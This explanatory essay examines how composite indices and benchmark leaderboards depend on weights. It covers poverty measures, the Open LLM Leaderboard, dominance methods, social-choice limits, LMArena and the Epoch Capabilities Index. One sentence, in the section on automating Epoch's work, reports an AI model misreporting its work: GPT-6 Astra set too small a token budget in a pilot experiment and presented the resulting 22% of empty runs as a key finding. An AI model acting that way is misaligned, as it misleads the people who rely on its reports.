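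A ranking is "robust" here if it holds whatever the unknown overlap is, with the weights held fixed. The table shows how much the count depends on those weights. When distance gets a third of the weight, a household far from all six services scores exactly one third. The rule requires more than a third, so the distance data alone cannot show that any household is poor. When distance gets two thirds of the weight, being far from four services is enough to count as poor. Shifting weight towards the indicators whose overlap is known makes more rankings certain, but that is no reason to think distance matters more than education or housing. At most three pairs can be robust under all three weightings.

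The order of the municipalities looks much steadier if the independence assumption is right. Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski tried 20 alternative choices of weights, distance cutoffs and indicators, and the rank correlation with their main results never fell below 0.93. But the assumption is doubtful because deprivations tend to cluster in the same households. Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski suggest that statistical offices make a cheap improvement by publishing tables showing how pairs of deprivations overlap.

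### Limits on how far the weights may move

A single index depends on weights that a critic may reject, while full dominance can fail because of a small reversal on one test. Light proposes a middle course that gives each test a reference weight and sets a minimum and a maximum around it. One population ranks above another if it does at least as well under every weighting within these limits. Very tight limits amount to using a single index, and very loose limits amount to requiring the population to do at least as well on every test.

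Light illustrates the idea with the poverty comparisons of Duclos and colleagues, in which each test is a definition of poverty, such as being below both of two poverty lines, or below at least one. The weights apply to these definitions, unlike the weights in the HDI, which set how much income counts relative to health.

In the original example, East's poverty rate is 40% under both definitions, while West's is 100% under the union definition and zero under the intersection definition. With equal reference weights, East averages 40% and West 50%. East remains no poorer than West as long as the intersection definition gets at most 60% of the weight. East therefore ranks ahead if each weight must lie between 40% and 60%, but the towns can't be ranked if the range is widened to between 35% and 65%.

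Foster, McGillivray and Seth's formula for the HDI gives the same answer. East's advantage at the reference weights is 10 points and its largest deficit is 40, so a critic can replace 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, of the weighting before the ranking fails. Replacing a share r of the weights leaves each test with at least (1 − r) of its reference weight, so the minimum weight here is 40%. Light's version adds separate maximums and is also easy to compute. Every test gets its minimum weight, and the rest goes to the least favourable tests first, up to their maximums.

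Light tried the method on two groups of Brazilian online sellers, one with a strong delivery record and one with a weak record. On later orders, the stronger group had the higher average on every measure of service, but it did not dominate because its orders were about half a percentage point more likely to fall below one particular level of carrier speed. An ordinary dominance test would have shown only that dominance failed. Light's method compared the groups on 23 tests of how often service was poor. Only one test favored the weaker group, and the stronger group still ranked higher as long as that test was allowed no more than about 98% of the weight.

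The limits and the list of tests still need a justification. Light suggests equal reference weights if there is no reason to favour any test, but adding several similar tests to the list would then give more weight to what they all measure.

### One index or separate figures

Some economists would rather not combine the dimensions at all. In *On multidimensional indices of poverty* (2011), Martin Ravallion argued for a *dashboard*, a set of good separate measures published side by side. One can accept that poverty has many dimensions without reducing it to a single number. A health ministry needs health figures, because a poverty index can fall while health gets worse. He also objected to analysts choosing the weights, which he thought should reflect the choices poor people would make for themselves.

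Alkire and Foster replied in the same journal that year, in *Understandings and misunderstandings of multidimensional poverty measurement*. They mainly argued that a dashboard cannot show whether deprivations fall on the same people, as with East and West. They also pointed out that their index can be broken down by indicator. Under the "at least two" rule in the household example, 60% of households are both poor and deprived in schooling, and 40% are both poor and deprived in each of the other three indicators. The four figures average 45%, which equals H × A. A dashboard would show 60% for water rather than 40%, because it would include Q, which the rule does not count as poor.

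Gerovska Mitev and Stojkoski conclude from this exchange that an index should come with its components. This answers part of Ravallion's objection, since each ministry can find its own figure. But the components still depend on the weights and the cutoff k, which determine who counts as poor.

Alkire and Foster are right about the overlap, but a government can show it without an index. It can publish how many people have no deprivations, one, two and so on, and which deprivations most often occur together, without weighting anything. Four figures are enough for two dimensions, but ten dimensions have 1,024 possible combinations, so some summary is unavoidable.

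The case for a rule with cutoffs is stronger when a government has to decide who gets help. A counting rule determines whether R or S qualifies for a benefit, which separate national figures don't do, but the government then has to defend the weights and the k that made one eligible and the other ineligible.

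## Benchmark suites: what happens when the weights are changed or dropped

A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks run on many AI systems, usually to rank them by average score on a public leaderboard. That average is a composite index with equal weights, so it is open to the same objections as the HDI. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested the average from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, on which the company Hugging Face ranked 4,576 language models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover following precise instructions (IFEval), hard reasoning puzzles (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and exam questions in 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro).

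The results show how much this ranking method depends on its weights, but not which system leads now, because the models are from an earlier generation. They include many variants of Qwen2.5 and Llama.

### Six scores, about two dimensions

Sha and Zhao began by measuring how much independent information the six scores contain. Their measure, *effective dimensionality*, uses principal components. These are combinations of scores along which the models vary, chosen so that they are uncorrelated and the first captures as much of the variation as possible. If σᵢ² is the variation along component i, and pᵢ is its share of the total, then

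effective dimensionality = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σpᵢ²

The effective dimensionality is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation, and 6 if six components have equal shares. On the leaderboard, the first component accounts for 75.6% of the variation. The square of that share is 0.57, and the squares of the other five shares add about 0.03, so the effective dimensionality is 1/0.60, or about 1.7. It ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 in the seven subgroups of models that Sha and Zhao checked.

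If the value were exactly 1, and every score rose along that one component, any positive weights would produce the same ranking. But 1.7 is the value for all the models together, and most readers of a leaderboard care about the top. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and repeated the calculation on groups of 500, they got 2.65 for the weakest group, 1.40 for fairly strong models and 2.52 for the strongest. The six scores agree much less among the strongest models than among those just below them. Sha and Zhao think this is probably because the developers of the top models trained them with different aims.

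Newer tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) show a similar pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses 16 systems on 5,896 tasks from dozens of benchmarks. The first component explains 67.1% of the variation between systems in benchmark scores, but only 32.0% of the variation in results on single tasks. Scores from 16 systems have at most 15 components, so by the formula above the effective dimensionality is at most 2.2 for the benchmark scores and at most 7.4 for the tasks. Some of the extra variation is probably luck, because a system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The rest comes from real differences between systems, which benchmark averages hide.

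### Ten thousand random weightings

Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks and recorded which model came first under each set. When every possible weighting was equally likely, the leader differed from the equal-weight leader in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. They repeated the test with weights that were closer to equal or further from it. The left column gives the standard deviation of a single weight around its average of one sixth, calculated from the distributions they used.

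| Typical distance of a weight from one sixth | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 14 percentage points (all weightings equally likely) | 38% |
| 29 percentage points | 63% |

These percentages depend on how the weightings are drawn, so they are not probabilities that some other model is "really" the best. The first row is the most damaging for the leaderboard. Few people could defend a weight of 17% for mathematics over one of 12% or 22%, yet changes of about that size put another model first in roughly one draw in eight.

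The equal-weight leader ranked 441st on MATH. It doesn't dominate any of the 440 models above it on that test, and none of them dominates it, because a model that did would have a higher average. Someone who wants a model for mathematics has 440 better candidates by this test, but can't tell that from the leaderboard's top position.

Still, the experiment narrowed the field from 4,576 models to 23. All 23 are maximal, since every weight was positive. There may be many other maximal models, because some never come first under any weights. Suppose that on two tests one model scores 100 and 0, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 and 45. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but under any weights one of them has a weighted average of at least 50. Trying every weighting finds the models that are best if capability is a weighted sum of scores, but it can miss a good all-rounder.

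### Removing a benchmark

BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Together they get a third of the weight in the average. Sha and Zhao consider MMLU-Pro redundant because leaving it out changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Leaving out IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than leaving out any other benchmark does.

Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader down to fourth place and a variant of Qwen2.5-72B up to first. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946, so about 2.7% of pairs, or some 280,000, changed order, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

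This happened partly because removing a benchmark changes the weights of the others. BBH and MMLU-Pro together had 33% of the weight. Removing MMLU-Pro left BBH with 20%, so the other four benchmarks gained 13 percentage points in total. Removing even an exact duplicate of another benchmark would shift the weights in this way. A benchmark that is redundant for describing thousands of models can still affect which of them ranks first.

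Other selections changed the ranking more. With only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. The worst choice of four benchmarks reversed the order of about 12% of all pairs. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights does. But leaving a benchmark out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so they are comparing large changes in the weights with small ones.

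They also prove a limit on how well any average can represent two abilities. If two standardised scores have correlation ρ, the best positive weights are equal, and the average then has a correlation with each score of

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Across all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5, so an average of the two can have a correlation of at most 0.87 with both. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation is −0.64 and the limit falls to 0.42. Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign largely to a different mix of model sizes. How well an average represents both benchmarks therefore depends on which models are compared, and a buyer choosing between models of similar size may be in the second situation.

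### Comparing systems without weights

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on many data sets and several metrics without choosing weights. The method needs only to be told whether each metric is cardinal or ordinal. Differences on a *cardinal* metric are meaningful, so going from 70% to 80% accuracy is as large a gain as going from 80% to 90%. An *ordinal* metric gives only an order, such as running time recorded as slow, medium or fast.

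The method then considers every utility function that fits those scales. A utility function turns a classifier's results on one data set into a single value, and it fits if it meets two conditions:

- The value rises whenever one metric improves and none gets worse.
- A larger improvement adds at least as much value as a smaller one. An improvement counts as larger if it gains at least as much on every cardinal metric and covers at least the same range on every ordinal one, as going from slow to fast covers going from medium to fast.

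One classifier dominates another if its average utility across the data sets is at least as high under every utility function that fits. Jansen and colleagues call this *generalised stochastic dominance*, or GSD. If all the metrics are ordinal, GSD is the stochastic dominance economists use to compare populations. If all are cardinal, the only functions that fit over the full range of scores are weighted sums with positive weights, so one classifier dominates another when its average is at least as high on every metric. With a mixture, GSD uses the size of differences only where it is meaningful.

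The *GSD-front* is the set of classifiers that are maximal under this ordering. Jansen and colleagues illustrate it with the accuracy and training time of three classifiers on four data sets.

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.70, slow | 0.80, medium | 0.90, fast | 0.95, slow |
| Second classifier | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
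| Third classifier | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

The second classifier beats the first on every data set. It beats the third on data sets 3 and 4 but loses on 1 and 2, so comparing them one data set at a time leaves that pair unranked. GSD compares only the collections of results, regardless of which data set each came from. The third classifier's four results, read from right to left, match the second's in three places and are higher in the last, with 0.99 against 0.96. The third classifier therefore dominates and is the only member of the front.

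This reordering is valid only if the data sets are interchangeable samples of one kind of problem. The six benchmarks on Hugging Face's leaderboard are not interchangeable, because a high score in mathematics does not make up for a low score in following instructions. To apply GSD there, an analyst would have to treat the benchmarks as separate metrics and find something else to sample over. Deciding whether to treat a test as a dimension or a sample replaces some of the argument about weights, and can matter just as much.

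### Testing for a place in the front

A benchmark suite contains only some of the data sets it could have contained, so a classifier may be in the front by luck. Jansen and colleagues therefore start from the assumption that the classifier does not belong there, which means that at least one competitor dominates it, and test each competitor separately:

1. Find the fitting utility function that is least favourable to the competitor, and calculate the competitor's average advantage under it. If the advantage is zero or more, the competitor dominates in the sample.
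2. Randomly redistribute the two classifiers' results between them many times, and repeat the calculation each time.
3. Reject the claim that the competitor dominates if the real figure is lower than at least 95% of the reshuffled ones.

If the test rejects dominance by each competitor, the classifier is significantly in the front. If it rejects dominance by only some of them, a stricter version of the test can still place the classifier in the front of a smaller group. A further check measures how many data sets could be unrepresentative before the conclusion fails.

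They tried this on seven standard classifiers and 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, with accuracy as a cardinal metric and training and prediction times as ordinal ones. In the sample, only four of the 21 pairs of classifiers were ranked: a simple decision tree dominated gradient boosting, support vector machines and two kinds of regression. This left the decision tree, random forests and nearest neighbours on the front. The ordinary comparison of one data set at a time eliminated none of the classifiers.

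The test then placed support vector machines in the front of a group that included four of the other six methods but not the decision tree. This result would hold even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets were unrepresentative. In a second experiment, on 62 data sets, the test did not find significant evidence that a newly proposed classifier belonged in the front of a group with five established ones.

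The decision tree's win over gradient boosting is odd, because boosting is usually more accurate. Some of the fitting utility functions put nearly all their weight on accuracy, so the tree must have had at least as high an average accuracy in these data, and speed alone cannot explain its win. The reason may be poor settings for boosting, since OpenML's users upload results with whatever settings they like. Dropping the weights does not correct for unfair test conditions like these.

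Jansen and colleagues recommend using the front to check whether a new method could improve on existing ones, not to find a single best algorithm, since the front often has several members. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) applies the same approach to the methods language models use to choose their next word, and also leaves some pairs unranked.

### A full ranking from degrees of violation

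*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) produces a complete ranking of language models by measuring how far each pair is from dominance. With one metric, the method sorts each model's results from worst to best and compares them position by position. Suppose model X scores 2, 5 and 9 on three tasks and model Y scores 3, 4 and 6. X is behind by 1, then ahead by 1 and 3. The *violation ratio* for the claim that X dominates Y is the share of the total squared differences that comes from positions where X is behind, which is 1/(1 + 1 + 9), or 9%. For the claim that Y dominates X, it is 91%. A ratio of zero means the claimed dominance holds fully, and a ratio of one means the other model dominates.

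With several metrics, results no longer have a single order from worst to best, so the method instead pairs the two models' results in the way that minimizes the total shortfall. It then divides that minimum by the smallest total possible when differences in both directions count. Rioux and colleagues use a smoothed version to make the search fast and the statistics reliable. In this version, the ratio never reaches exactly zero.

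The models are ranked using either an absolute or a relative test. The absolute test sets a maximum ratio and counts one model as nearly dominating another if their ratio is below it. The relative test needs no maximum because it averages each model's ratios against all the others and prefers the model with the lowest average. Both tests compare every pair in both directions, which takes 132 tests for 12 models, so each result must meet a stricter standard of evidence. Each model then earns points based on its significant wins and losses, and these points determine the ranking.

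Each of the 12 models answered up to 5,000 instructions. Nine automatic metrics scored the answers, mostly by comparing them with a reference answer. The new ranking was closer to a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements than were two alternatives that first merged the nine metrics into one number. This is modest support for the new ranking, because the standard also came from a language model.

The method also reintroduces weights. It adds up shortfalls across metrics, so a metric with a wider numerical range counts for more, and rescaling a metric can change the ranking. Partial dominance avoided the need for weights by leaving some pairs unranked. Because each model's position depends on its average ratio against all the others, adding a third model can also change the order of two models.

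### Tasks as voters

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, has dealt with this last problem since the 1950s. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task in a suite as a voter who ranks the models. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies to any suite that combines rankings and ignores the size of the scores. With at least three tasks and three models, no method can meet all of these conditions:

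- No single task decides every comparison.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method gives an answer for every possible combination of task rankings.

Many suites rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins, and so break the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and model 3 wins 7, so 1 and 2 tie for first. Now a fourth model enters, and the tasks rank the four as follows:

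| Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Three | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Two | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

The first three models are still in the same order on every task. But model 2 beats the new model on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. Model 2's developer could have produced this result by submitting a slightly worse copy of its own model. If a law placed duties on the developer of the top-ranked model, model 1's developer could avoid them by submitting the same new model.

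Averaging raw scores avoids this, because adding a system doesn't change the others' averages. In *VOTE’N’RANK* (2023), Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues added systems one at a time to a ranking on the language benchmark GLUE and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the first two. This never happened with the average score, but it happened about eight times with a points system equivalent to win rates as the list grew to 30 systems. Averaging, however, assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on another. The choice of rule also affects comparisons with people. On the harder benchmark SuperGLUE, the human baseline came first under three of the voting rules but not under the average.

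Zhang and Hardt therefore test score averages differently, by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same proportion, which changes the ranking just as lowering the task's weight would. They are in effect searching for the weights that change the ranking most, whereas Sha and Zhao drew weights at random. On the top 100 models of an earlier Hugging Face leaderboard, with no task's weight below half of the largest, they could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs and move one model about 45 places. When they allowed far more unequal weights, they could reverse 54% of pairs. The same test reversed only 11% on GLUE, whose tasks agree much more on how models rank.

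Across seven suites that average scores, the more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more of the ranking researchers could reverse by adding noise, with a correlation of 0.96. For eleven suites that use win rates, where they added weaker models instead of noise, the correlation was 0.61. The direction is expected, since weights cannot affect the ranking when all the tasks agree. The strength of the relation matters to suite designers because adding tasks that measure something new gives a fuller record of what models can do but makes the overall ranking less dependable.

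One way around Arrow's theorem remains, because real tasks may never produce the problematic combinations of rankings that its fourth condition allows. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) explores this possibility and reports a regularity called single-peakedness in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed in a line such that each task ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority votes between pairs of models then never form a cycle like the one in the nine-task example, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1.

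### The same votes from different voters

LMArena, a popular leaderboard, uses people as voters. A user sees answers to a prompt from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site fits a *Bradley–Terry model* to these votes. This gives each language model one quality score, on the assumption that its chance of beating another model depends only on the difference between their scores.

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show what this can miss with six models, a to f, and two invented populations. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with varied tastes. For every pair of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the alphabetically earlier one. The votes are therefore identical, and the leaderboard ranks the models from a to f both times.

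Model f comes last in both rankings, although it is the favourite of 40% of users in the divided population. In the varied population, it is everybody's fourth choice. If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the varied population finds their favourite among a, b and c, but 40% of users in the divided population get the three models they like least. As with the two invented towns in the discussion of poverty, the published totals do not show which preferences belong to the same people.

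The votes do show signs that one quality score is not enough. If each system from a to f beats the next one 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model expects a to beat c about 69% of the time and f about 88%. In the votes, a beats each of them only 60% of the time. But both populations depart from the model in the same way, so better statistics on the same votes could not distinguish them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard for the top of a leaderboard. A list of k models is *locally stable* if no model outside it is preferred to every model on it by more than 1/k of users. In the divided population, the list a, b, c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third. Putting f in the top three would fix this, even though f loses every pairwise vote.

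Haghtalab and colleagues then simulated users whose tastes clustered around LMArena's rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When users stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed to meet the standard. When users varied somewhat more, only the top five failed, and when they varied a lot, every list passed. The two methods the researchers designed passed in every case. These methods need several comparisons from each user and must control which models that user sees, so they cannot use the votes LMArena has already collected.

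## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one number for many benchmarks

Averaging scores is only fair if all the systems were tested on the same benchmarks, which is rare. Developers choose which results to publish, and a benchmark stops being useful once every new system scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can rank systems that were tested on different benchmarks. It is made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a single scale of general capability, built from 41 benchmarks using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index assumes that each system has one underlying capability, so unlike dominance, it can rank any two systems with enough scores.

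### One curve for each benchmark

The model, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for comparing students who sat different exams. Each system has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they give an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It is close to 0% for systems far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% where C equals D, and close to 100% for systems far above it. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs in between. The table compares WeirdML, in which systems write machine-learning code for unusual data, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

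| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems with ECI scores near 145 well, but it is nearly useless for comparing systems with much higher ECI scores. Systems at 170 and 180 would both score over 99% on ARC-AGI, but about 88% and 94% on WeirdML.

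The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of claim and compares the index to IQ. The objection seems right, because stretching part of the scale and bending every benchmark's curve to match would predict the same benchmark scores. The systems would also stay in the same order, so the problem affects claims about how far ahead a system is more than claims about which one is ahead.

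### Linking systems that took different tests

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. System X took only the easy test and system Y took only the hard one, and each scored 50%. A third system took both and scored 80% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, the third system's capability is ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1, or about 14 points, above the difficulty of the easy test and equal to the difficulty of the hard test. The hard test is therefore about 14 points more difficult, and Y is about 14 points more capable than X, although they took no test in common.

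With real data nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It also lets scores scatter around each curve, more on some benchmarks than on others. This gives each system a range of plausible capabilities, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. Barry (2026) introduced this version in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, partly so that Epoch could compare models directly. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

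These probabilities depend on the assumption that "more capable" refers to a single number. If it doesn't, linking tests can produce misleading rankings. Suppose A scores 60% and B scores 50% on a test with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1. A also scores 30% on a second test with the same difficulty and slope, which B doesn't take. A's estimated capability is then about 148 and B's is 150, so B ranks higher even though A beat it on the only test they both took. If one number did describe each system, A's 30% would suggest that its 60% was partly luck. But if the second test measures a different ability, B might have scored even lower on it.

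Epoch limits this problem by running its own evaluations and including a system only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The index is monotone, meaning that a higher score never lowers the estimate, when two systems have been evaluated on the same benchmarks and the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and scatter are held fixed.

### Hidden weights and specialists

The fitting procedure determines how much each benchmark counts in the index, without anyone choosing the weights. A benchmark has the most influence on a system's estimate when its curve is steep at that system's level and results stay close to the curve. Results can scatter through luck or because the benchmark measures an ability that doesn't rise with the others, and the procedure treats both as noise. A test of an unusual ability therefore tends to count for less, even if a buyer or legislator cares a lot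 about that ability.

A specialist might score 90% on a programming benchmark and 20% on three others, all with difficulty 150, slope 0.1 and equal scatter. Its capability would come out at about 145, which corresponds to an expected score of 38% on each benchmark. A generalist that scores 40% on all four would get 146 and rank higher. Readers could not infer the 90% from the specialist's index score. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A more extreme specialist, with 95% on one benchmark and almost nothing on the others, would get no score because it would not have four results in the required range.

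Perfect scores also cause a problem, because the statistical distribution that Epoch uses cannot produce exactly 100%. Epoch changes these scores to 99.9%. The fit depends on a score's log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), and going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 91%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% affects the results.

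Separate scores for software engineering and mathematics recover some of the lost detail. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates a system's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A system with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a system with a general score of 160. Other researchers have extended the model to four capabilities and added people as test-takers.

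### The case for a single ranking

Even so, one number describes these systems surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, which means that systems that score well overall tend to score well on each benchmark. For example, systems that do better at science questions also tend to do better at playing games and fixing software bugs. The weights are also similar in size. The twelve largest range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond.

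If the tests agree this broadly, the choice of weights matters little for systems that are far apart. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and few differences in specialisation are large enough to reverse a gap of that size. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty halfway between the two, GPT-5 would be expected to score 73% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27%.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an example of how large such differences can be. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and 167. Astra's software score was therefore two points below its general score, and Fable's was three points above. If those gaps stayed the same, Astra would need a general lead of more than five points to lead in software as well. At 14 points a year, that is about four months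 of progress at the frontier. The single ranking is therefore fairly dependable for leading systems released a year apart, but much less so for rivals released within a few months of each other.

Half the variance is also less than the 67% and 76% found for two other collections of benchmarks, and it implies an effective dimensionality between two and four. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch filled in the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the common pattern look stronger than it is.

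### "Claudiness"

The second component contrasts two groups of benchmarks. These are the ones with the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
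| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | the hardest mathematics problems | −0.26 |

A high value means a system is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than expected from its general capability. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Both can have low values because the component measures a system's relative strengths and weaknesses, independent of its general capability.

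When every weight in the first component is positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights, so the mixture is not evidence of anything by itself. Epoch therefore compared the sizes of the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise.

Later results make the pattern more likely to be real. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks, and worse on math, than their general scores would predict. But the math gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If Anthropic can narrow the gap that quickly, "Claudiness" probably reflects what the company chose to work on more than any fixed limit of its models.

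### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay to train them.

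The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat programs built for particular language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is also evidence for it, although training for one industry could help with others.

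Epoch suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual task that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep explanation. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of tests.

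Robotics may come close to such a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat the other general models run with the same software and most systems built specifically for robots. This favours the deep explanation, though related material may still have been in its training data. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much mathematics is in their training data, then comparing them on tasks outside mathematics.

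The answer determines how well the index predicts abilities that nobody has tested. In a deep world, a high score is a reason to expect high ability on untested tasks, including dangerous ones, but in a contingent world it is a poor guide to anything developers did not train for.

### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that it set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

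In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each output by the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee doing the same task that it meets. Epoch could hand over a task only if the output scored 100%. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Sol achieved this on any task, although OpenAI promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A partial score can be of little use, as a failure in the October round shows. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

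Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. Going from zero to full marks on one task would therefore raise a simple average by nine points, so a 17-point gap is suggestive but could depend on two or three tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model gained about five points on the index and none on Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's gained 17 points on those tasks.

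In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also tested both models, using 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | about the same | neither |
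| Epoch's own work | 82% | 65% | Fable 5.2 |
| GDPx, overall | below first | first | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Fable 5.2 has the higher average on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher average on GDPx, so Fable must be ahead on at least one of Epoch's tasks and Astra on at least one part of GDPx. Neither model dominates the other, unless one of the two overall leads is due to chance.

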